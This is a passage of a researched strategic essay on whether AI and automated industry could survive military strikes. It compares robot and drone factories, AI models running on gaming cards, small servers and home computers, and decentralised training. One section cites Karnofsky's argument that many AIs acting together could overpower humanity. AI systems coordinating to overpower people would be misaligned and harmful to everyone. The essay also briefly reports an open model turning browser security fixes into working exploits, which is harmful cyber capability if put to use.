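- A Chinese industry committee claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

The committee released its figure at a conference promoting the industry, so the lower counts are probably safer to use. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

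Smart Analytics Global expects robot shipments to grow from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030. They would double about every 16 months, close to the pace in Epoch AI's study. But half a million a year is at most a tenth of the 5 to 15 million that Epoch thought possible if demand surged.

Few humanoids do factory work. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" is a broad category. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), an account of Counterpoint's data by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the third-quarter growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as theme parks and shops. Factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials, and Counterpoint expected faster growth there in the first half of 2027. Exceptions include the Chinese maker Agibot, whose robots load machines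 and help with assembly for a few manufacturers.

People still do most factory work. Automation is usually measured by robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea leads with 1,220, while Germany has 449 and China 166, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in The Robot Report. So even South Korea has about eight factory workers for each robot, and China has about 60. Density doesn't measure what share of the work robots do, but these factories clearly could not run without people.

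Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. If the two countries' industries started at that ratio and both could double every year, the United States would need a head start of a little over three years to draw level. An American government might then see Chinese robot factories as a greater danger than Chinese data centres. China's advantage would shrink if AGI changed production so much that today's robots were of little use.

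### What happened to Russia's drone factory?

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on how well factories survive attack. Russia makes most of its long-range attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,200 kilometres from Ukrainian positions. Ukraine first hit it in April 2024. Radio Svoboda recorded more drones reaching the area in April and June 2025, but there is no public evidence of serious damage, according to Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou* (2026).

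The factory grew anyway, from two buildings in 2021 to about 116 by 2026, according to a count by CSIS researchers that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN cited from the British newspaper The i Paper. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) describes further expansion in September. Russia was also building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026).

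Output appears to have risen too. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August 2026 that Russia was making about 3,000 of its newer jet-powered drones a month, according to El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026). By the autumn the agency's estimate was about 4,000, out of some 10,000 drones of all kinds. CSIS gave a lower total of more than 5,500 a month, according to Ekonomim's *Savaşın drone cephesinde yeni gelişme*. The estimates may count different types of drone, and Ukraine has reasons to stress the threat when it asks allies for air defences, but none of them shows a fall in production.

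Two analysts quoted by The i Paper explain why the attacks achieved so little. Luke Coffey of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, credits strong air defences and new buildings designed with air attack in mind. Marc DeVore of the University of St Andrews says Russia has workers assemble the drones with many individual fibreglass moulds, so the factory has little critical equipment whose loss would stop production at once. He thinks Ukraine would have to strike fairly regularly to disrupt production.

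DeVore's explanation might not apply to a robot factory. Alabuga has housing for about 20,000 workers, and its output depends largely on their labour. A factory with no people would be full of expensive machinery, which might make it easier to cripple. But the damage might not last if robots could make and install the replacements. The Ukrainian attacks were also few and fairly small, so they are weak evidence of what a great power could do with hundreds of missiles.

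Russia's supply lines look more vulnerable than its assembly halls. The factory gets chips, engines and metal alloys from China by rail, and DeVore suggests economic and diplomatic pressure on China could make those harder to obtain. Material shortages may also limit growth. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, reports leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant that could raise output by 78% by 2029, which suggests Russian planners considered the carbon-fibre shortage serious enough to justify a new plant.

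### Could a state spread its factories out?

Ukraine, by contrast, is within range of Russian missiles and makes many of its own drones in small workshops scattered around the country. If a country makes 10,000 drones a month in one plant, a successful attack could stop production. If it spreads the work across 200 workshops, destroying one cuts output by 0.5%, and the missile may well cost more than the workshop.

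The argument for spreading production across small workshops resembles the one for local inference, where many small computers replace a few large data centres. A drone's design is a file, like a model's weights, so destroying a workshop doesn't destroy the design. In both cases the attacker runs out of targets worth a missile. But both arguments work only if the small sites together produce enough, and small sites are less efficient. A workshop, for example, can't use the specialised machinery that lowers a large plant's costs.

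A workshop that assembles robots needs a constant supply of motors, batteries and chips, whereas a computer someone already owns needs only electricity to run AI. Many of the robot parts come from a few large suppliers, so spreading out the final assembly may just make those suppliers the targets instead.

Dispersing production would also be harder in an industrial explosion than in a drone war. A small team can assemble a light drone on a bench, but nobody can make steel or carbon fibre that way, and an automated economy would have to multiply those heavy industries. They could be spread over many medium-sized plants, at some cost. A state that tried to make everything in workshops would be hard to bomb but would probably grow much more slowly, which would give its rivals less reason to fear it.

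### What if the robots carry their own AI?

Robots run from a data centre would stop if an attacker destroyed it, and one site could control a great many of them. Part 1 of Binder's series gives a central estimate of one petaflop of computing power, or a million billion calculations a second, to match a human brain. A server with eight GPUs supplies about 30 petaflops, and people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, so one server could replace more than a hundred workers. On those figures, the work of ten million people would need about 76,000 servers drawing roughly 900 megawatts, a little less than the largest AI campus of 2026 can supply.

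This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the same workforce would need about a hundred such campuses, and no single attack would stop it. If it were a hundred times lower, a small server farm would be enough.

Another way to avoid the problem is to run a robot's AI on board, so that it can keep working, at least for a while, if the nearest data centre is destroyed. LG and Nvidia announced in 2026 that they were developing a humanoid with Nvidia's Jetson Thor chips, which are designed to go inside robots, and a model called Isaac GR00T as its "brain", according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder*. They plan to show it in early 2027. Some drones in Ukraine already carry software that keeps them on course after jamming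 has cut their radio link.

On-board AI costs more than AI run in a data centre because a robot's chip sits idle while the robot is charging or waiting for parts, whereas a data centre can switch its chips to other work. The robot also has to carry the chip and power it from its battery, which limits how capable its model can be.

Designers can divide a robot's computing between the robot and a data centre. Binder describes robots in which a large language model handles high-level control, such as deciding what to do next, while other systems handle the fine movements. The language model could run in a data centre and the other systems on board. If an attacker destroyed the data centre, the robots might be able to keep making the same part from the same materials, but they would need help when a machine broke down or the army wanted a different weapon. Human engineers could give that help,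 much as they do now, or a smaller computer at the factory could run the language model, if it were powerful enough.

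## How capable is the AI that runs on a home computer or a small server farm?

A small computer can replace a destroyed data centre only if it can hold a good enough model and run it at a useful speed. In 2026 a gaming computer could run models that scored about as well on standard tests as the world's best models had a year or so earlier. A server that cost as much as a luxury car could run models roughly half a year behind the best. Both sets of models probably lag further on work that takes hours.

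### Memory and speed

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights. The memory it needs is

parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB. No gaming card has that much memory. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes 16 GB. Rounding the weights reduces the model's quality, usually a little at 4 bits and more below that.

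The card also needs room for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI assumes that the model takes up 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice, the cache about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and other software about 2 GB. On those figures, the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 26 GB. It fits on Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090 (32 GB), but not on the older RTX 4090 (24 GB). Epoch puts the limit at about 40 billion parameters for the 5090 and 27 billion for the 4090.

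Long answers need more memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and at that length the cache would take about 16 GB, which pushes the same model past the 5090's memory limit. Programmers have ways to shrink the cache, so long answers make the model harder to run on a 5090 but not impossible.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights in use. For a single conversation,

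tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists a 512-bit memory interface. At 28 billion bits a second on each line, that comes to about 1,790 GB a second, so a 16 GB model could produce at most 112 tokens a second. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,010 GB a second, for a ceiling of 63.

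Real speeds are lower. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog and so only a rough guide, reports 30 to 40 tokens a second, about half the ceiling, for models of 27 to 31 billion parameters at 4 bits on an RTX 4090. That is several times faster than most people read, but a reasoning model that needs 20,000 tokens to reach an answer would take about ten minutes at 35 tokens a second.

### Models that read only part of their weights

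A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small part of the network picks a few experts for each token. The other experts stay in memory unread. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters determines how much the chip reads for each token.

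The table applies the two formulas to real models of different sizes, at exactly half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 60 GB | 3 GB |
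| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 20 GB |

The Qwen model is slightly larger than the Gemma model but reads a tenth as much data per token. Intelligibberish reports that Qwen runs at 100 to 120 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, against about 30 for Gemma. The formula puts Qwen's upper limit at more than 600, so other delays matter more once the chip has little to read.

Mixture-of-experts models suit computers that have plenty of memory but read it slowly, such as Apple's larger laptops. BatiAI's *Mistral Small 4 119B GGUF* offers a 4-bit version of Mistral Small 4 in a 68 GB file and recommends it for a Mac with 96 GB of memory. A laptop that reads 500 GB a second could generate at most about 150 tokens a second with this model, compared with about 7 for a dense model of the same size.

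### What a small server can hold

A much larger model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 525 GB, or about 16 times the memory of an RTX 5090, and reads about 24.5 GB for each token.

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has 96 GB of memory, so eight of them have 768 GB, enough for the model and its cache. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) describes GLM 5.2 running on a server with eight of these cards, or on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk. Mistral AI says its Mistral Large 3 runs on a single server with eight A100 or H100 chips, which data centres bought in large numbers in the early 2020s. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which would be just enough to hold the 1.05-trillion-parameter model.

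The workstation card reads memory about as fast as the RTX 5090. If a server splits the model's layers across eight cards, each token passes through the cards in turn, which limits one conversation to about 73 tokens a second. While one card works on that conversation, the other seven can serve others. A dense model of the same size would manage about three tokens a second, so models this large would be impractical on a small server without mixture-of-experts designs.

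These cards cost roughly $8,500 each in 2025, so eight cost nearly $70,000, not including the rest of the server. A small company, a university department or an army unit could afford that.

The RTX 5090 graphics card launched at $1,999, but by mid-2026 the cheapest American listing was $3,899, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026). The Next Web found one Asus version at $4,982. The main cause of the increase is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in huge quantities. Their growth is making it more expensive to run AI at home, at least for now.

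### How far behind is a gaming card?

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card lagged the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test. Epoch plotted each group's leading scores by release date, drew a trend line through them, and measured the average time between the two lines.

| Test | What it involves | Average lag |
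|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People choose the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was the best model available. By July 2025, the best model had reached 87%.

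The four lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with that warning, since developers can't get the answers to a popularity vote in advance, though they can learn what voters like. Small models were catching up there, gaining about 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models.

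The scores may also be slightly too high. Epoch assumed 4-bit weights when working out which models would fit on a card, but took the scores from leaderboards and developers, who don't necessarily test the 4-bit version that a home user would run.

Epoch doesn't seem to have repeated the comparison in 2026, but its other data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch has also scored two small open-weight models from April 2026.

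- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the field in March 2025. That is a lag of a little over 12 months.
- Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4, about the same as o1 in December 2024. That is a lag of between 15 and 16 months.

The best model on the list at the time scored 158.6, so Qwen was 13.5 points behind, which is about a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Epoch's 90% interval for Qwen runs from 142.1 to 148.1, so the lag could be anywhere from about 10 months to 16 or a little more.

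The lag on a single gaming card has probably stayed close to a year since 2025. The apparent doubling probably reflects the switch to the ECI, which measures capability differently from Epoch's original study. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in the same month as that study, scored about the same on the ECI as the frontier models of 11 months earlier.

A year is a long time when the frontier gains 14 points in it, but small models are also improving quickly. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 130.8 in March 2025, so the Gemma line gained more than 11 points in about 13 months on the same kind of hardware. *The Hardware Stood Still*, an ailocal newsletter, reports a similar claim by Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the best open model that would fit on a 128 GB laptop went from 10 to 47 on one index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed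 the same. The newsletter is an AI-drafted summary of his post, so it is weak support for the exact numbers.

### How far behind is a small server?

Someone with a server can use larger open-weight models, which are closer to the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged by finding the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the ECI. It rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older leader.

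Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the first effect. It uses 17 tests and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap had been widening since R1 came out.

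The private tests may slightly exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. But according to the same analysis, the gap on real work is probably larger than on any test, because the big closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* points the same way, listing an October 2026 finding that the best open model trailed by 6 to 7 months in hacking and other cyber skills.

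A model half a year behind the frontier is still very capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. In another report on Epoch's list, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A government that lost all its data centres but kept a few servers running such a model could still use it for spying and cyberattacks.

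The best open models are getting too big for small machines, though. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about 1 trillion parameters in July 2025. Its successor a year later, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 1,400 GB, which would fill 15 of the 96 GB workstation cards. That is still only two servers, but far beyond any home computer. In the middle of 2026, Interconnects ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored 157.3 on the ECI, a score the frontier had passed about four months earlier.

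### How soon do small machines catch up?

Osman expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM 5.2 by late 2027. He cites a study of 51 open models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the 5090 can hold about 40 billion, so an equally good model would have to be about 19 times smaller to fit. At the study's rate, that would take a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, which is close to his forecast of 17 to 18 months.

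The ECI suggests models on a gaming card could match GLM 5.2 sooner. GLM 5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, a level frontier models first passed in November 2025. If models on a gaming card trail the frontier by 12 to 16 months, they would reach that score between November 2026 and March 2027.

Both calculations extend a trend in test scores, the measure on which small models look best. Osman, who runs a company that helps people set up AI on their own hardware, says that Qwen 3.6 27B beats an older Qwen model almost 15 times its size. Qwen's documentation supports this only for some coding tests, and the larger model still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, so knowledge will probably be the last thing to catch up. It could make up some of the difference by looking things up, if it had an internet connection or a local library.

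In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder makes a longer-term forecast about models as capable as Anthropic's best 2026 systems. He expects small models to match the larger ones on real work 6 to 12 months after they match them on tests.

### Is AI getting cheaper?

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is an average factor of at least 3.3 a year, though the pace varied a lot between tasks. Better algorithms and better chips both contributed, and they also make it possible to run last year's best model on a gaming card.

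Running the newest models at full strength has become more expensive because they produce many more tokens per answer. Epoch found that the average output of reasoning models was growing about fivefold each year. At that rate, even if the price per token fell by a factor of 3.3 in a year, each answer would cost about 1.5 times as much.

For home users, the main drawback of longer answers is the wait. An RTX 4090 that takes ten minutes to write a 20,000-token answer uses about a cent's worth of electricity, but an answer five times as long would take 50 minutes. A data centre could run the same question on faster hardware.

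Any particular AI ability becomes cheap within a year or two, but the best available ability stays expensive. A state can rely on small machines for a task such as translating intercepted messages once they do it well enough. It can't rely on them if it needs better AI than its rival, because the rival will be running something newer.

### Do small models fall further behind on long tasks?

Most of the tests above consist of questions that a model can answer in one go. An AI worker would have to work for hours, and small mistakes accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and another 98%. The difference would be hard to notice on a single step, but if a job takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it, the better model succeeds 37% of the time and the other less than 2%.

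*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) measured this kind of collapse. In one set of tasks, set in a physical environment, GPT-5 variants succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude 4 fell from 96% to 4%. The models in the study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, would not fit on a home computer as far as anyone outside the companies knows, but they score 145.9 and 142.3 on the ECI. The two small models of April 2026 score almost the same, so they may well fail in the same way.

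*LOCA-bench* (2026) compares open and closed models by giving them the same job with more and more background material. With 8,000 tokens of material, most of the models got more than 70% of tasks right, and the leading open models did about as well as the closed ones. The closed models did better from around 32,000 tokens, and with the longest material they were two to three times as accurate. One open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, kept up until 64,000 tokens.

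The open models in that test were large and need a server. Gaming cards are also limited by the cache, which on Epoch's assumptions would take about 28 GB for 32,000 tokens and leave almost no room for the model. Newer designs use much smaller caches, but home users still have to choose between a larger model and a longer job.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon. METR times human experts on each task, then finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives METR's result for Kimi K2 in November 2025 as 58 minutes, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released almost nine months earlier. At an 80% success rate, Kimi K2's time horizon was only 15 minutes. There seems to be no public measurement of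 this kind for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

A user can make up for some unreliability by trying again. If a model succeeds with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. In a forum post, louismegatron applied this to METR's older data and found that Chinese open models could match the leading American ones by running twice, and still cost less. But attempts at the same task are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. Someone also has to tell which attempt worked. Retrying helps much less when the gap between models is wide. The model in the earlier example that succeeds less than 2% of the time would need about 26 independent attempts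 to match the better model's 37%.

People can also supervise the model. Another commenter on the LessWrong analysis programs with both a frontier model and Qwen 3.6 27B, and likes the smaller one for routine work because it needs close attention, which keeps the programmer familiar with the code. A model like this would still be useful to a state at war, but it helps experts and does little to replace them.

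### Does human-level thought need a large computer?

All of this concerns existing models. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a laptop uses, and some researchers take this as a sign that a better kind of AI could run on very little hardware.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt at an estimate. His most direct method is to count signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate the effect of one signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second to imitate them all. Another method is to start from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers can imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.

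Carlsmith also works out an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain using 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. He concludes that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Binder's estimate of how many robots one server could run also uses 10^15.

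An RTX 5090 gaming card has 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second. Each core can do two operations per cycle, so the card can do about 10^14 operations a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, ten of these cards would match a brain. The signal-counting method gives a range of a tenth of a card to a thousand cards.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, goes further in his 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient. He argues that a chip could carry out the brain's method of learning and planning with far fewer operations than simulating every cell would take. He expects this method to be quite different from today's language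 models.

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the algorithm. Carlsmith says his figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

Another problem is memory, which is already the main limit on small computers. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses needs one byte, storing them all takes 100,000 GB, the memory of more than 3,000 RTX 5090s. Carlsmith's comparison covers only arithmetic, not memory. Byrnes's supporters could answer that the number of synapses greatly overstates how much information a person holds, since a 16 GB language model can already answer questions on far more subjects than anyone has studied. That is a fair reply about factual knowledge, but it is less clear that it applies to skills such as judgement and movement.

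The amount of computation used in learning is also some evidence, though it is ambiguous. At 10^15 operations a second, a person's brain does about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, about 500 times as many, and Grok 4 was not AGI. Byrnes would take this as a sign that current algorithms are wasteful and much better ones are possible. A sceptic could say it shows how little anyone has learned from the brain so far.

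If Byrnes is right, a rival that found the algorithm could run it on computers that many gamers already own, and an attack on the rival's large data-centre campuses would not stop it from doing so. A government that thought there was a 20% chance he was right would have to lower q, its estimate of the chance that a strike works, by up to a fifth, even before considering air defences or how quickly the rival could rebuild.

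## If capable AI runs on small machines, do large data centres still matter?

Large data centres would still matter a great deal to a state that wanted more or better AI than its rival, but much less to one that only wanted to keep the AI it had. Keeping an ability takes only a copy of the weights and a machine that can hold them. Using that ability a million times at once takes a huge number of chips and the electricity to run them. Building a better model takes chips that can work together, plus many more for the experiments before the final training run.

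### What does more compute buy?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the usual argument for the power of numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AIs could overpower humanity if they worked together against it, even if none of them was cleverer than a person. A state that commanded those AIs would have the same advantage in numbers.

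Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. The compute that trained the AI could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times as many people as serve in the American armed forces, including reserves. Training a model is so much more expensive than running it that anyone who can afford to train one can also run a great many copies.

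The number of copies is very sensitive to the inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It would be about 30 million on Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 operations a second would match a brain. If xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the same compute would run only about 160,000 copies of a human-level AI for a year at Karnofsky's rate, or 16,000 at Carlsmith's. Grok 4 is not a human-level worker, so these figures only show how many such workers the training compute of 2025 could have supported.

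The calculation also assumes that AI needs much more computation to learn than a person does. A person learns a profession in about 30 years. If an AI could learn with as little computation, training it would take 30 years of one brain's work, which is only enough compute to run 30 copies for a year. A state could then train the AI on a few machines, but would still need large data centres, or a great many small ones, to run millions of copies.

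More copies help only with work they can share. Suppose a weapons project takes 10,000 hours of thinking, and 1,000 of those hours have to happen in order because each step depends on the one before. The project will take at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, however many copies work on it. Copies that think ten times faster could finish in as little as 100 hours, or about four days. A data centre can speed up a copy by spreading its model over many chips joined by very fast links, so that each chip has less of the model to read. A home computer usually has only one graphics card.

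More compute also allows more attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves a hard engineering problem on 1% of attempts, each attempt takes one card ten minutes, and a simulation shows at once whether the answer works. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. One card would need nearly 17 hours to make them all, while 100 cards would need ten minutes. If the model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, one card would need almost two years for the same 63% chance, while a site with 100,000 cards would need ten minutes.

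The same goes for AI research. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many experiments of a given size, and might not be able to run the largest ones at all.

### Ten million homes against one data centre

If a data centre uses 2 kW for each accelerator, including cooling and networking, a 1-gigawatt site would hold 500,000 accelerators. Ten million homes with one capable gaming card each would have 20 times as many chips. The table compares the two, using illustrative round numbers.

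| | One large site | Ten million homes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Power per chip, including the rest of the machine | 2 kW | 0.6 kW |
| Total power | 1 GW | 6 GW |
| Speed of each chip | 3 H100s | A tenth of an H100 |
| Total speed, in H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 1 million |

The homes have far more chips but only two thirds of the computing power, because each home card runs at a thirtieth of an H100's speed. If the cards ran at a fifth of that speed, the homes would be ahead, with 2 million H100-equivalents. A fifth is a high estimate for most computers. Hazy Research estimates that the average AI-capable PC performs 150 trillion simple operations a second and an H100-class chip about 2,000 trillion, which makes the PC about a thirteenth as fast.

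In theory, ten million homes have roughly as much computing power as one very large data centre. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level worker needs 10^14 operations a second, which is about what an RTX 5090 can do. If that is enough, each home could run one, and the country would have ten million extra workers that no single strike could stop, though in practice it would get much less.

The homes would draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, the output of six large nuclear plants and nine times what the site would use for the same computing. An ordinary socket could supply the 600 watts each home would need. Hazy Research counts this as an advantage because local machines use existing wiring, while new American data centres wait for grid connections. But at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the card all year would cost its owner nearly $800, so most people would not do it for free.

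**Ownership.** The state does not own the cards, so it would have to persuade, pay or compel the people who do. The largest volunteer computing effort on record, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A frontier data centre of late 2025 could do about 3 × 10^20, over 120 times as many. If a third of the ten million owners lent their cards for eight hours a day, they would supply about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of what the site has.

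A large model split across home computers would answer slowly. One gaming card can hold only a small model, and a trillion-parameter model would need around 20 cards in 20 homes. For each token, the homes would have to work in turn, each passing its results to the next. If each handover took 20 milliseconds, a token would take 0.4 seconds and a 20,000-token answer over two hours, against about ten minutes for a small model on one card. The homes could work on other conversations while they waited, so their total output might still be respectable.

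Home computers are therefore much better suited to running millions of copies of a small model than to running one large model quickly. Work that divides into millions of separate small jobs would lose the least by moving to them.

### How much everyday AI use could move?

Stanford's Hazy Research group tested how much of the work people now give to large models could go to small ones. They gave models with fewer than 20 billion parameters a million real chat and reasoning questions that needed only one reply. Between them, the small models correctly answered 88.7%. The useful work local AI did per watt rose about 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed more to this than better chips.

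The group proposes a hybrid system that sends each question to the smallest model that can handle it and keeps the large data-centre models for the rest. This cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59% on real traffic, compared with sending everything to the cloud. The group estimates that the 70 to 80 million AI-capable PCs and Macs in the United States could add 30–40% to the country's data-centre inference capacity, and that a hybrid system could answer two to four times as many of these questions.

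Most of that last gain seems to come from using smaller models, wherever they run. Hazy Research assumes that the large model needs about six times as much computation per question as the small one. With perfect sorting, a data centre that sent the easy 88.7% of questions to its own small model could answer nearly four times as many as before. The group also found that data-centre chips do at least 1.4 times as much useful work per watt as local ones running the same model.

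The share of questions that can move to laptops also differs from the share of computing that can move with them. Suppose a data centre handles 1,000 requests, of which 887 are simple and use one unit of computing each, and 113 are long tasks, such as writing a program, that use 50 units each. Moving all the simple requests to laptops would free only 14% of the data centre's computing. The Stanford questions leave out tasks with many steps, which small models seem to do worst and which would probably take up most of AI workers' time.

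The PCs' share of the total is probably shrinking as well. At Hazy Research's speeds, 75 million PCs equal about 5.6 million H100s. If American data centres had the equivalent of 10.8 million H100s at the end of 2025 and grew 2.6 times in a year, they would have about 28 million a year later, and the PCs would add about 20%. But if an attack destroyed 90% of the data centres' compute, the PCs would have twice as much as the surviving data centres. Both comparisons assume every owner runs their PC at full capacity, but a country that had been bombed might still take home computers more seriously than one at peace.

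### Can small machines train the next model?

Training is harder to spread out than inference because the machines normally have to exchange corrections after each batch of examples. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run 5,000 years.

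Researchers have found ways around this. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine or group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before it shares anything. That cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. Developers also compress the corrections, or send only the largest ones.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Anyone could join, and a blockchain kept track of the rewards. The participants' machines worked for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange corrections compressed more than 146-fold, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model was about as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,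 against Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on some other tests.

Covenant-72B shows that 20 small server farms can train a model together, which is good evidence that slow links between sites need not stop training. Covenant-72B is much weaker evidence that small machines could do the same, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which are data-centre chips.

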